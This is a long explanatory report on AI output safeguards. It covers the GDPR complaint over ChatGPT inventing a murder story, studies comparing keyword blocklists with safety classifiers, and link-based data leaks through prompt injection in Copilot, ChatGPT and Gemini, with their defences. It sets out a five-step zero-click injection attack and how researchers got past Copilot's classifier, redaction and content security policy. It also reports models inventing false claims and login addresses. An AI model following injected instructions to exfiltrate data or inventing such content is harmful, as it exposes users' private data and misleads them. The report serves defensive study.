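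Holmen wrote to OpenAI and received a template reply. In his complaint, he asks the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model to produce accurate results about him. He also asks for a temporary limit on the use of his data and suggests a fine, which under the GDPR can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

OpenAI's terms warn that its output may not always be accurate. noyb treats this as an admission that the company can't comply with the law, and one of its lawyers, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, said that a "tiny disclaimer" isn't enough. noyb wants OpenAI to fine-tune the model instead. ChatGPT could then still answer questions about Holmen, and might answer them accurately, but fine-tuning can't guarantee that the model never repeats the murder story. Blocking his name comes closer to guaranteeing that,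 but it leaves users with no information about him.

By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT had already stopped telling the story about Holmen. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that noyb attributed this to ChatGPT's new ability to search the web. If that is right, search helped Holmen more than OpenAI's reply did, even though OpenAI had neither blocked his name nor corrected the model. Search might not help everyone equally. heise online also mentions a court reporter whom ChatGPT had called a criminal after mixing him up with the cases he covered, and a web search for his name would presumably bring up those same cases.

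Both complaints have moved slowly. noyb tried to keep Holmen's case in Norway by arguing that OpenAI's Dublin office was mostly a sales operation with no real power over the model. The Irish regulator became the lead authority anyway. The last step in noyb's log of the case is dated June 30, 2025, and the case was still pending in November 2026. In Schrems's case, the Austrian authority decided in September 2024 that it wasn't solely responsible for the complaint, and the Irish regulator passed it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. noyb's list of cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, still showed the complaint as pending after two years and five months.

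### Whether OpenAI still blocks names

The five remaining names still stopped ChatGPT in December 2024. There seems to be no published test from 2026, so it is unclear whether the 2023 filter is still in use.

OpenAI still removes personal information from ChatGPT's answers. In 2024 its privacy policy told people to ask for removal if a correction wasn't possible. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated in August, says the company will consider requests for correction or removal in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models".

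OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes the procedure. The person sends proof of identity, links to the chats and reasons why the information is wrong or out of date. OpenAI then weighs the request against free expression and the public interest, and may refuse. Information about someone's public role is more likely to stay, so a request to hide everything about a mayor would probably fail. OpenAI says it can't investigate disputed facts independently and relies on the evidence people send. This could be awkward for someone in Holmen's position, who would have to document that a crime never happened.

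OpenAI asks people who want information kept out of ChatGPT's answers to specify whether it is a name, an email address, a phone number or a web address. A simple matching rule could handle any of these, but OpenAI doesn't say how it keeps the information out after approving a request.

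## Tests of blocklists against trained classifiers

Checks can be wrong, as when Apple's filter blocked a microphone filename and a professor's name stopped ChatGPT, but these cases don't show how often. Researchers measure a check's error rate by running it on many texts that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. They have tested many trained classifiers this way, but have rarely tested a blocklist and a classifier on the same model answers. The limited evidence suggests that short keyword lists miss most harmful text and that classifiers miss less. When harmful answers are rare, though, most answers that either method blocks are likely to be harmless.

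### Precision, recall and rare harm

Precision is the share of blocked answers that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful answers that the check blocks. The false positive rate is the share of harmless answers that the check blocks.

```text
precision           = harmful answers blocked / all answers blocked
recall              = harmful answers blocked / all harmful answers
false positive rate = harmless answers blocked / all harmless answers
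```

Suppose an app produces one million answers, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its check catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest.

| | Blocked | Shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

The check has a recall of 90%, but only 900 of the 10,890 answers it blocks are harmful, a precision of about 8%. It wrongly blocks only 1% of harmless answers, but these outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1. Psychologists call overlooking this the base-rate fallacy, for which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites a 1980 paper by Bar-Hillel.

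A developer can raise precision by lowering the false positive rate or by running the check only where harmful cases are more common. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) uses the same rates for a system that detects deception, and calculates that cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 47.4%. Running the original check only where one case in 100 is harmful would raise it to 47.6%.

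The problem doesn't show up in many published tests because about half of their texts are harmful. The check in the example would have a precision of 99% on such a set. Its recall and false positive rate are more likely to carry over to a real app, provided the app's texts are similar to those in the test.

The example also assumes a more accurate check than some tests have found. *ExpGuard* (2026) tested guard models, which are language models trained as safety classifiers, on text from specialized fields. Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught an average of 48% of the harmful answers at a false positive rate of 1%, and 65% at a rate of 5%.

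### Harmless text with bad words, and hate without them

Three older studies exposed the two main errors. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined the effects of a blocklist on C4, a huge collection of English web pages for training language models. C4's creators had dropped every page containing any word on a list first written to keep bad words out of a search engine's suggestions.

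The list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages. Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups were about medicine, science, law or politics. The list also removed 42% of the pages that a dialect model classed as African American English and 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those it classed as White-aligned English.

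The totals for C4 imply that the removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed. A longer page is more likely to contain a listed word, and one match was enough to remove it. For the same reason, a blocklist is more likely to flag a chatbot's long answers than its short ones.

Trained classifiers can also react too strongly to single words. To test this, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 21 people at 16 organizations that deal with online hate, then wrote the 3,728 short test cases in *HateCheck*. Of its 29 tests, 18 contain hate and 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble it, such as ones where members of a group use a slur for themselves. The researchers tested two versions of BERT, an early language model, and two commercial products, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table gives the share of cases each one classified correctly.

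| Test | BERT, version 1 | BERT, version 2 | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly stated hatred of a group | 88.6% | 90.7% | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Hate that uses a slur | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Harmless: slur that a group has reclaimed | 39.5% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Harmless: swearing without hate | 99.0% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Harmless: "No [group] deserves to die" | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |
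| Harmless: quoting hate to condemn it | 26.6% | 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |

Perspective caught almost all the open hatred, but it also flagged nearly every sentence that negated a hateful statement. It had evidently learned not to flag ordinary swearing, which a simple word list can't do, but not to account for negation. SiftNinja missed most hate without slurs and flagged most reclaimed slurs, much as a list of slurs would.

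In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) studied the opposite error, missing hate that contains no offensive words. They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, example sentences about 13 minority groups and had it write 274,186 more, half of them toxic and half harmless. For 14,174 of these, they used a classifier's scores to steer GPT-3 toward sentences the classifier would misjudge. Of all the sentences, 98.2% contained no slurs or swear words. Human reviewers labelled 94.5% of the toxic sentences in a sample as hate speech.

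Hartvigsen and colleagues tested classifiers, not blocklists, but by their figures a list of slurs and swear words would catch at most about 6% of the toxic statements about any of the 13 groups. Adding the groups' names to the list would catch far more, along with a similar number of harmless statements. Classifiers could learn to do better, since further training on ToxiGen improved their results on three sets of human-written hate by 7% to 19%.

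Some earlier test sets would have overstated how well a word list works, because researchers had collected the texts by searching for keywords. In one set from 2017, only 30% of the texts contained no slurs or profanity.

### Keyword lists and classifiers on the same chats

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 compare a keyword list with trained classifiers on text from chatbots. The most direct comparison is in *Lattice*, by Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues (2026) at the company Distyl AI. They tested four systems on 652 conversations between users and AI assistants, half of them harmful.

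The keyword system looked for words such as "suicide", "kill" and "abuse". The second system was Llama Guard 3. The third, NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, used a general model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge the chats. The fourth, Distyl AI's own Lattice, used the same model with rules it had developed from 100 labelled chats. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the measured precision and recall.

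| System | Precision | Recall | Harmless chats blocked | Precision if 1 chat in 1,000 were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 95% | 32% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98% | 50% | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 82% | 93% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Lattice | 90% | 93% | 10% | 0.9% |

In Broadhurst and colleagues' comparison, the keyword list missed two thirds of the harmful chats and Llama Guard missed half. The two systems that used GPT-4o-mini missed only 7%, but they blocked 10% to 20% of the harmless chats, too many for most consumer apps. Lattice ranked first by F1, a score that combines precision and recall, with 91% against 48% for the keyword list. An app with very few harmful chats might still do better with Llama Guard.

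These figures are rough. Keyword matching wrongly flagged about five chats and Llama Guard about three, so the difference could be chance. The chats come from a collection built to study safety, and its harmless examples probably resemble harmful ones more than ordinary conversation does. The labels also cover whole conversations, including the user's messages.

A much larger blocklist did far better in another test. Bakulin, Kopanichuk and colleagues (2025), in *FLAME*, built a list of about 100,000 phrases for a medical chatbot. They had a language model write messages on banned topics, collected phrases of up to three words from them, and discarded any phrase that also matched one of 20,000 safe messages. The software reduces each word to its dictionary form, so one entry covers "die", "died" and "dying".

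On 9,178 messages, 54% of them on banned topics, FLAME had a precision of 98.7%, a recall of 90.9% and a false positive rate of 1.38%. If only one answer in 1,000 were on a banned topic, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 6%. Bakulin and colleagues did not test a trained classifier on these messages, so their results don't show which method is better. Their list worked best on answers from the model whose text they had used to build it, so a developer who changes models would need to build a new list.

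Wrongful blocks add up over a chat. With a false positive rate of 1% per message, a chat with five answers would have a 4.9% chance of at least one wrongful block, or almost 10% if the user's five messages are checked too. In a live chatbot, the researchers found that the share of chats with a wrongful block was only about 1.8 times the rate per message, which they attribute to most people using the chatbot safely.

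The newest guard models still share some of the faults of word lists. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran two word lists, two older classifiers and three guard models on sentences from web pages. One of the lists was the sexual vocabulary used for C4. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The C4 list's agreement was 0.25 with Llama Guard 3 and about 0.50 with each of the other two guard models, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard.

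Among sentences that at least one list or older classifier had flagged, the C4 list flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Qwen3Guard flagged 68% and 44%, respectively. Two students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of those that a guard model flagged and 88.5% of those that a list or older classifier flagged. These aren't error rates for a chatbot, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the students were deciding whether to keep web text.

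### Delay, cost and language

In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured the speed and running cost of several checks on English prompts. The checks were designed to detect attempts to get around a model's safety rules, so the accuracy figures don't apply to answers, but the times should be similar for answers of similar length.

| Check | Time per text | Cost per million texts |
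|---|---|---|
| Word-pattern filter | Under 1 millisecond | Not given |
| Simple classifier that weighs word frequencies | 3.4 milliseconds | $0.17 |
| Small neural network, 130 million parameters | 24.3 milliseconds | $6.80 |
| Language model trained as a classifier, 2 billion parameters | 48.5 milliseconds | $13.54 |

The most expensive check costs about a thousandth of a cent per text, so an app that already pays a provider for each answer saves little by skipping it. Larger guard models can be slower. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) reports delays of up to 3.7 seconds, and 7.88 seconds for a general model that reasoned before judging. Newer designs are much faster. *RealGuard* (2026) cut the time for a guard model with 8 billion parameters from 792 to 57 milliseconds, and *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production system with a median delay of 19 to 25 milliseconds. FLAME's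 list took 2 to 5 milliseconds. Most users wouldn't notice the difference between 57 milliseconds and the two shorter delays.

There seems to be no published test of blocklists against classifiers across languages. Classifiers are weaker outside the major languages. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) lists dialects, text that mixes languages, and languages with little training data as particular problems. A developer can translate the text into English first. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) tested this approach across 17 languages and found that it usually beat an off-the-shelf classifier.

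Translating a blocklist is less promising, as Apple's Danish list suggested, so someone who knows the language has to write one. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the English tests to ten languages. Most of those languages had no direct equivalents for reclaimed slurs or for harmless words that look like slurs, so it had to leave those tests out.

### When a blocklist is worth keeping

Speed was once the main argument for blocklists, but it now matters mostly on phones and in very large services. Predictability is a better reason to keep them, as is the ability to find the entry that caused a block. A reader of Apple's files could see that a politician's name was misspelled, whereas a similar gap in a classifier would show up only in testing. A list of 100,000 phrases is harder to audit by reading, but a developer can still look up the phrase behind any block.

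A developer can also add a word to a blocklist within minutes, as OpenAI presumably did when it began blocking names in 2023. Changing a classifier has traditionally required collecting examples and retraining it. This advantage is shrinking because some newer classifiers take their rules from a prompt. *Exstill* (2026) gives OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard as an example and notes that this flexibility requires extra computation.

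The argument against relying on a blocklist is that most harm doesn't depend on particular words. Simple classifiers that weigh word frequencies have a similar weakness. When Majhi and colleagues tested one on attacks from sources it hadn't trained on, its recall fell from 95.5% to 27%, while a small neural network caught 97.5% of the attacks. But the simple classifiers beat the larger language models on deliberately disguised text.

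A blocklist suits strings that the app should never print, such as a slur or the code name of an unreleased product. Self-harm, harassment and sexual content need a classifier, because a helpful answer and a harmful one can use the same words.

### Combining the two

As with Apple's layers, blocking an answer when either check flags it reduces misses but adds false positives. Blocking only when both flag it does the opposite. The table shows the expected results for one million answers, 1,000 of them harmful, based on the measured rates for keywords and Llama Guard and assuming that the two checks err independently.

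| Rule | Harmful answers caught | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords alone | 320 | 680 | 16,800 | 1.9% |
| Llama Guard alone | 500 | 500 | 10,200 | 4.7% |
| Either may block | 660 | 340 | 26,800 | 2.4% |
| Both must agree | 160 | 840 | 170 | 48% |

Adding the keyword list to Llama Guard would catch up to 160 more harmful answers and block up to 16,600 more harmless ones. Both increases would be smaller in practice because of the overlap that Stranisci and colleagues found. If Llama Guard already caught every harmful answer that the keyword list catches, adding the list would catch no more harmful answers.

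Majhi and colleagues put a word-pattern filter in front of a classifier and let either one block a prompt. The average time fell from 49 to 32 milliseconds, but F1 also fell, from 0.968 to 0.909, most likely because the patterns blocked harmless prompts that the classifier would have passed.

Another arrangement is a cascade, in which a check that needs little compute screens every answer and sends only the suspicious ones to a stronger check. According to *Exstill*, Anthropic's earlier classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run its model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. Its newer design screens all traffic with a small detector that uses the model's internal activity, and sends what it flags to a stronger check.

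A cascade keeps false positives low because the stronger check can overrule the first, but it can't recover anything the first check misses. A keyword list with a recall of 32% would therefore make a poor first stage. A classifier can also fail there if it gives wrong results with high confidence. In Majhi and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar attacks, the first classifier passed 72% of the attacks with high confidence, so they never reached the stronger model.

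For most consumer apps, it makes more sense to run a classifier on every answer and keep a short blocklist only for words that are never acceptable. An ambiguous word, such as *breast* in the recipe app, could instead lower the score at which the classifier blocks an answer, and the lemon chicken would probably get through. The developer should then test the classifier and blocklist together on a sample of the app's own answers, because *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) warns that results on deliberately difficult examples don't predict error rates in ordinary use. If only one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 would be large enough to estimate the false positive rate, but it would contain only about ten harmful answers, too few to estimate recall. The developer therefore has to collect or write harmful examples separately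 to measure it.

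## Link checks in Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini

A link check decides which web addresses an assistant may show in an answer or open by itself. An address can leak private data before anyone reads or clicks it, because loading a picture or a preview sends the whole address to a server, including any data the model has put in it. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers repeatedly got data past the link checks in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant. ChatGPT and Gemini now have stricter checks, which look at the exact address or at where it came from. These checks make leaks harder, but they do much less to stop an assistant from sending someone to the wrong login page.

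### How an address leaks data without a click

Here is the invented address of a picture:

```text
https://pictures.example/banner.png?trip=lisbon-12-may
```

The browser contacts the host server, `pictures.example`, and sends it the rest of the address, including everything after the question mark. Websites commonly log the addresses that people request, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out. The part after the question mark is usually harmless, such as a page number, but here it reveals that someone is going to Lisbon on May 12.

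An attacker can use a prompt injection to make an assistant write such an address. The leak happens in five steps.

1. The attacker sends the user an email that contains instructions for the assistant.
2. The user asks the assistant an ordinary question about the inbox, and the assistant reads that email along with the others.
3. The model follows the instructions and writes an image address that includes something private from another email.
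4. The app displays the answer, and the user's browser requests the image.
5. The attacker reads the private text in the server's log.

Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the user doesn't have to open the email or click anything. If the attacker used an ordinary link instead of an image, they would normally get nothing until the user clicked it.

Encoding the answer, as the recipe app does, wouldn't prevent this, because chat assistants deliberately turn some of the model's text into links and images. The model writes these in Markdown, a plain-text format that marks headings, links and images with punctuation.

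Messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram can also load the address, because they fetch a linked page to show a preview of it. The security company PromptArmor warns that if an AI agent sends its answers through one of these apps, the preview can leak the data as soon as the message arrives. OpenClaw, an agent that people can talk to through Telegram, is exposed in this way by default. Removing every image from its answers would not fix the problem, because the messaging app makes the request.

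### Link redaction and content security policy

Link redaction means removing an address from an answer, or replacing it with a notice, before the app displays the answer. The redaction software searches the text for addresses and compares each one with its rules. It can miss an address that the display software recognizes, because the two programs may parse the text differently.

A content security policy is a rule that a website sends to the browser, listing the hosts from which a page may load images, code and other material. A policy for images might look like this:

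```text
Content-Security-Policy: img-src 'self' https://images.example
```

`img-src` applies the rule to images, and `'self'` stands for the website's own host. If an answer contains the Lisbon picture, the browser doesn't contact `pictures.example`, which isn't on the list, and so doesn't send the travel date there. The policy works even when redaction has missed the address, and nothing the model writes can change it.

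In May 2023, Microsoft used a policy of this kind to stop Bing Chat, then its consumer chatbot, from loading images that could leak data. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, by the researcher who reported the problem, describes the fix.

A content security policy is an allowlist that usually permits whole hosts, which is a weakness when a large host offers many services. Willison (2026) describes a leak in Superhuman, an email assistant whose policy allowed images from a Google host that also runs a service for storing whatever people send to it. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, a malicious email could make the assistant send out text from dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical ones. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and fixed the flaw.

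The policy also covers only what the page loads in the browser. It doesn't control a preview in another company's messaging app or a page that the assistant fetches from the provider's servers.

### The flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Copilot can read a company's emails, chats and files, so one malicious email can put a lot of data at risk. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyzes a flaw that let an outsider take data by sending a single email, without any action by the recipient. The attack got past Copilot's prompt injection classifier, link redaction and content security policy.

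Layers protect less against an attacker than against accidental harm, because an attacker can keep changing an email until it passes every layer and then send that version.

SearchLeak, a 2026 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, let the browser load content before Copilot had finished cleaning it. According to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*, it combined a way around the content security policy with a race condition, where the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. The victim had to click a malicious link, after which SearchLeak could expose email and stored files. The recipe app avoids this race condition because it finishes every check before it displays anything, but waiting is harder for an app that streams its answers.

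Varonis, the security company that found SearchLeak, reported another set of flaws in August 2026. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, attackers could use malicious links and false entries in the assistant's memory to extract sensitive data. Microsoft fixed the flaws on its own servers.

On December 3, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more zero-click leaks, a year after EchoLeak according to the title. Microsoft had already fixed them, one on September 17 and the others on November 11 and 15, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). The data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. A check on images in the displayed answer would cover only one of these routes. Code could send data out of the sandbox,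 the closed environment where Copilot runs it, even though Microsoft had documented that the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic.

Cato Networks, where Simonovich works, knows of no real attacks that used these three flaws. Cato and Varonis both sell security products and benefit from publicity about such findings, but the flaws were real, since Microsoft changed its software in response. They show that a determined researcher could get past Copilot's checks several times in two years, but not how often criminals have done so.

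### Why consumer assistants have the same problem

Copilot is a workplace product, but the leak can happen in any assistant that can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can trigger a request to an outside server. Consumer assistants increasingly do all three. Gemini summarizes people's email in Gmail, and ChatGPT can search both a user's messages and the web when answering a single question.

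Consumer chatbots had the problem first. Embrace The Red reported the image leak to OpenAI in early 2023, when the company had no program for rewarding such reports, and found little interest in fixing it. OpenAI added a first check in December 2023 but didn't explain how it decided which addresses were safe. ChatGPT's Mac and iPhone apps lacked the check, and Embrace The Red later found ways around it elsewhere. Further changes around August 2025 stopped the attacks it had demonstrated.

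SecurityWeek reports that researchers at the security company Tenable found a leak in Gemini's browsing tool, which reads web pages to help with a user's task. They got Gemini to include the user's saved information in a request the tool sent to an outside server, so checking the links in the displayed answer wouldn't have stopped the leak. Google fixed the flaw.

In July 2026, Willison described a leak from Anthropic's Claude, in which researchers obtained a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem itself. It stopped Claude's page-fetching tool from following links in the pages it fetched, which closes the leak but makes the tool less useful for research.

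An assistant may have access to less data from a consumer than from a company, but that data can be just as private. Consumers also depend almost entirely on the provider's defaults, while companies can have security staff who watch for unusual outgoing traffic.

### ChatGPT's index check

OpenAI considered letting ChatGPT open links only to well-known websites and decided this wasn't enough. Many trusted sites have redirects, which immediately forward visitors to another address, so a check of only the first domain can approve a request that ends up on an attacker's server. A short list of trusted sites would also block much of the ordinary web, and OpenAI worries that frequent false alarms would teach people to click through warnings without reading them.

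ChatGPT instead checks the exact address. OpenAI runs a crawler, a program that visits public web pages and records the addresses it finds in an index. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before ChatGPT fetches an address automatically, it looks for that address in the index. If the address is there, ChatGPT can load it, because an address that was already public is unlikely to contain something private from the conversation.

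Suppose the crawler has recorded `https://pictures.example/banner.png`. The same address with `?trip=lisbon-12-may` added would still fail, because the crawler hasn't recorded that version. The check only tests whether the address is new, so it doesn't have to determine whether the trip is private or `pictures.example` is a respectable site.

When an address isn't in the index, ChatGPT either tells the agent to try another website or shows the user a warning. The warning includes the address and a notice that the link isn't verified and may share data from the conversation. The user can copy the link or open it anyway. The January post recommends asking for another source if anything looks wrong.

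OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) calls the mechanism Safe Url. The mechanism also covers pages and bookmarks that the agent opens in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research, which writes long reports from many sources. Small applications that users create in ChatGPT run in a sandbox that looks for unexpected outgoing traffic and asks for the user's consent if it finds any.

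OpenAI relies on this check partly because it doesn't expect to catch every malicious email or page beforehand. It gives the example of a 2025 email that read like a routine message about a company restructuring. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked for research on that day's emails. OpenAI argues that recognizing such an email is much like recognizing a lie, and that a filter often lacks the context to do it. The index check limits what a deceived model can send out, just as a company can limit how much a customer service worker can refund in case a caller deceives them.

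In most of the attacks OpenAI knows about, the model refuses the malicious instruction, so the index check is needed only when that fails.

The check can produce false positives. A link to a parcel's tracking page or to a file shared among friends may be safe but appear nowhere on the public web. According to Embrace The Red, ChatGPT seems to treat an address as safe for the rest of the chat if the user typed it, which would avoid some of these warnings. The remaining false positives could still far outnumber real leaks. If one link in 20 were missing from the index and one in 100,000 carried stolen data, ChatGPT would hold back about 5,000 links for every real leak. Telling the agent to find another source, without asking the user, is a good way to handle most of these links.

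### The limits of the index check

OpenAI claims only that the check helps prevent an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through a URL. A page in the index can still contain false information, malicious instructions or a scam. OpenAI therefore treats the check as one of several defenses and expects attackers to adapt.

According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI's technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, acknowledges that small amounts of information can still leak through addresses the check accepts. An attacker who can't get a whole email may still want a short secret, such as a yes-or-no medical result. The blog's author suggests making such leaks harder by having ChatGPT reuse pages it has already fetched.

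Every part of ChatGPT that makes requests also has to use the check. Embrace The Red treats this as a practical risk, since a developer adding a new feature may not know about the check. The Mac and iPhone apps, for example, were missing it.

OpenAI has since introduced Lockdown Mode, a setting that limits outgoing requests more strictly. Willison reports that OpenAI was making it available to eligible personal accounts in 2026, including free ones. Like Anthropic's change to Claude, it reduces the risk by removing some of the assistant's abilities. It could be worth using when working with confidential documents in ChatGPT, but not when planning a holiday.

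### Gemini's image, link and origin checks

Gemini doesn't load images from outside addresses. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) says that software removes them from the Markdown, so EchoLeak's method of loading an image without a click doesn't work on Gemini. Removing all outside images is simpler than deciding which are safe. The user loses pictures from other websites, which matters little in an email summary but more in an answer about paintings.

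Google checks ordinary links with a system based on Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous websites. If the check flags a link in a document as unsafe, Gemini's summary shows "suspicious link removed" in its place. This fallback message is better than ChatGPT's old error for blocked names because the user still gets the rest of the summary and knows that a link was removed.

Gemini also has an origin check, which tests whether each link came from a source that can't alter it. For example, if a link in the answer matches the address of a newspaper article returned by a search tool, the tool took that address from its index and had no way to add the user's travel dates. If the model composed the address itself, it could have added anything it had read in the conversation. Reddy and Gujral recommend a similar principle for Copilot, with the software controlling access according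 to where information came from.

An origin check can accept some links that an index check would hold back. If a friend emails a link to a private photo album, the link may not be on the public web, but Gemini could copy it unchanged from the email. The copied link can't contain any data the model processed after the email was written. The same is true of a link in an attacker's email, because the attacker wrote it before obtaining the data. That link might still lead to a scam, so Gemini also needs the Safe Browsing check.

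These checks follow fixed rules, which Google can change quickly. Gavish (2026), who works on Google's security team, explains in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that Google controls link cleaning through a central set of configurations. When someone discovers a new attack, Google can add a rule, such as a text pattern, before it has retrained its classifiers. Blocklists of banned words have the same advantage. A quick rule may stop only the version of the attack that Google has seen, so the company also generates variants of each attack and uses them to retrain its classifiers and the Gemini model. Gavish doesn't expect to "solve" prompt injection permanently.

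In *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, Google tells users to avoid links from untrustworthy sources and to be careful with content from people they don't know. This advice is reasonable for email but harder to follow in a summary of several messages, where a reader may not be able to tell which sender supplied a link.

### Four checks on four addresses

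The differences are easiest to see with invented addresses.

| Address | What it is |
|---|---|
| `https://prize-claim.example/winner` | A public scam page that a search tool returned |
| `https://bigsite.example/out/7k2?trip=lisbon` | A redirect on a trusted site, which the model composed after a prompt injection |
| `https://pictures.example/b.png?trip=lisbon` | A never-seen address, also composed by the model |
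| `https://elmford-news.example/soup-festival` | A public article that a search tool returned |

In this example, the domain blocklist includes the scam site, and the domain allowlist includes `bigsite.example` but not the small newspaper. The index contains the exact addresses of the scam page and the article, but not the other two. The table shows how each check alone would treat the four addresses.

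| Address | Domain blocklist | Domain allowlist | Index check | Origin check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam page | Blocks | Blocks | Allows | Allows |
| Redirect with private data | Allows | Allows | Holds back | Blocks |
| Never-seen address with private data | Allows | Blocks | Holds back | Blocks |
| Public article | Allows | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

The index and origin checks stop both leaks and allow the article, but they also allow the scam page. The blocklist catches the scam but misses both leaks. Combining a blocklist with either of the newer checks would give the right result for all four addresses, and Gemini roughly does this with Safe Browsing and its origin checks. The allowlist blocks three of the four, including the harmless article, but misses the redirect. Checking where the redirect ends up could help, but a request to a permitted host can itself leak data, as the Superhuman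 case showed.

The checks can be wrong about real addresses. A new scam page may not be on any blocklist yet, and an article published five minutes ago may not be in the index. A model can also write a correct address from memory, and the origin check would then have no source to compare it with. OpenAI and Google don't say in their posts how often these mistakes happen.

### Wrong and invented login links

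A link can also do harm by taking someone to the wrong place. This can begin without an attacker, because a model can get an address wrong or make one up.

Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. Netcraft, which sells services for finding and removing phishing sites (fake pages that collect passwords), published the results in early July 2025. Its researchers asked where to log in to 50 brands, wording the questions as ordinary customers might, such as one who had lost a bookmark. The answers contained 131 hostnames on 97 domains. A hostname is the full name of a server, such as `login.bank.example`, and the domain is the part an organization registers, here `bank.example`.

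| What the domain was | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Owned by the right brand | 64 | 66% |
| Unregistered, parked or without content | 28 | 29% |
| Owned by an unrelated business | 5 | 5% |

A parked domain is one that somebody has registered but isn't using for a website. A criminal could register some of the 28 inactive domains, put up a fake login page and wait for a chatbot to send people there.

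Netcraft counted each domain once in its test, however often the model suggested it, so the real error rate for its questions could be well below the reported one-third. If a model answers the same question 100 times, giving the right domain 98 times and two different wrong ones once each, two of its three domains are wrong but only 2% of its answers are. Netcraft nonetheless concludes that more than one in three users could end up on a site the brand doesn't own, and SC Media's *Incorrect links output by LLMs could lead to phishing, researchers say* reports that a third of the login links were inaccurate. None of the wrong domains in Netcraft's results was an active phishing site.

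The test is also more than a year old, and many assistants now search the web before they answer. Searching should reduce invented addresses, but it can lead the assistant to pages that criminals have written. When someone asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, for the Wells Fargo login page, the top link was a fake page on Google's free website service, with the bank's real site further down.

That fake page would be hard for most of the checks to stop. A domain allowlist that includes Google would accept it, and a domain blocklist couldn't exclude it without blocking every other page on the service. Once a crawler had recorded the page, the index check would allow it too. It would also pass the origin check, because the address came unchanged from a search. A blocklist of full addresses could catch it, but only after someone had reported it.

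Criminals are producing such pages in large numbers. On GitBook, a service for publishing documentation, Netcraft found more than 17,000 AI-written phishing pages aimed at cryptocurrency users. ThaiCERT's *Experts Warn of New Phishing Threats Using LLMs* (2025) compares the tactic to manipulating search results, except that the pages have to look trustworthy to a language model as well as to a person. Netcraft also investigated a case in which someone created a fake service for cryptocurrency software and promoted it through tutorials, forum answers and dozens of code repositories. At least five programmers copied the malicious code, which would have sent payments to the attacker, into their own projects. Some of these projects showed signs of AI coding tools.

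The index check should help more with the invented domains. An unregistered domain has no pages for a crawler to find, so ChatGPT would treat a link to it as unverified. But the warning isn't well suited to this problem. The warning is that the link may contain data from the conversation and that users should make sure they trust it. Someone who has lost a bookmark and asks for the address has no good way to judge whether to trust the link, and may conclude that it is safe because they see no private data in it.

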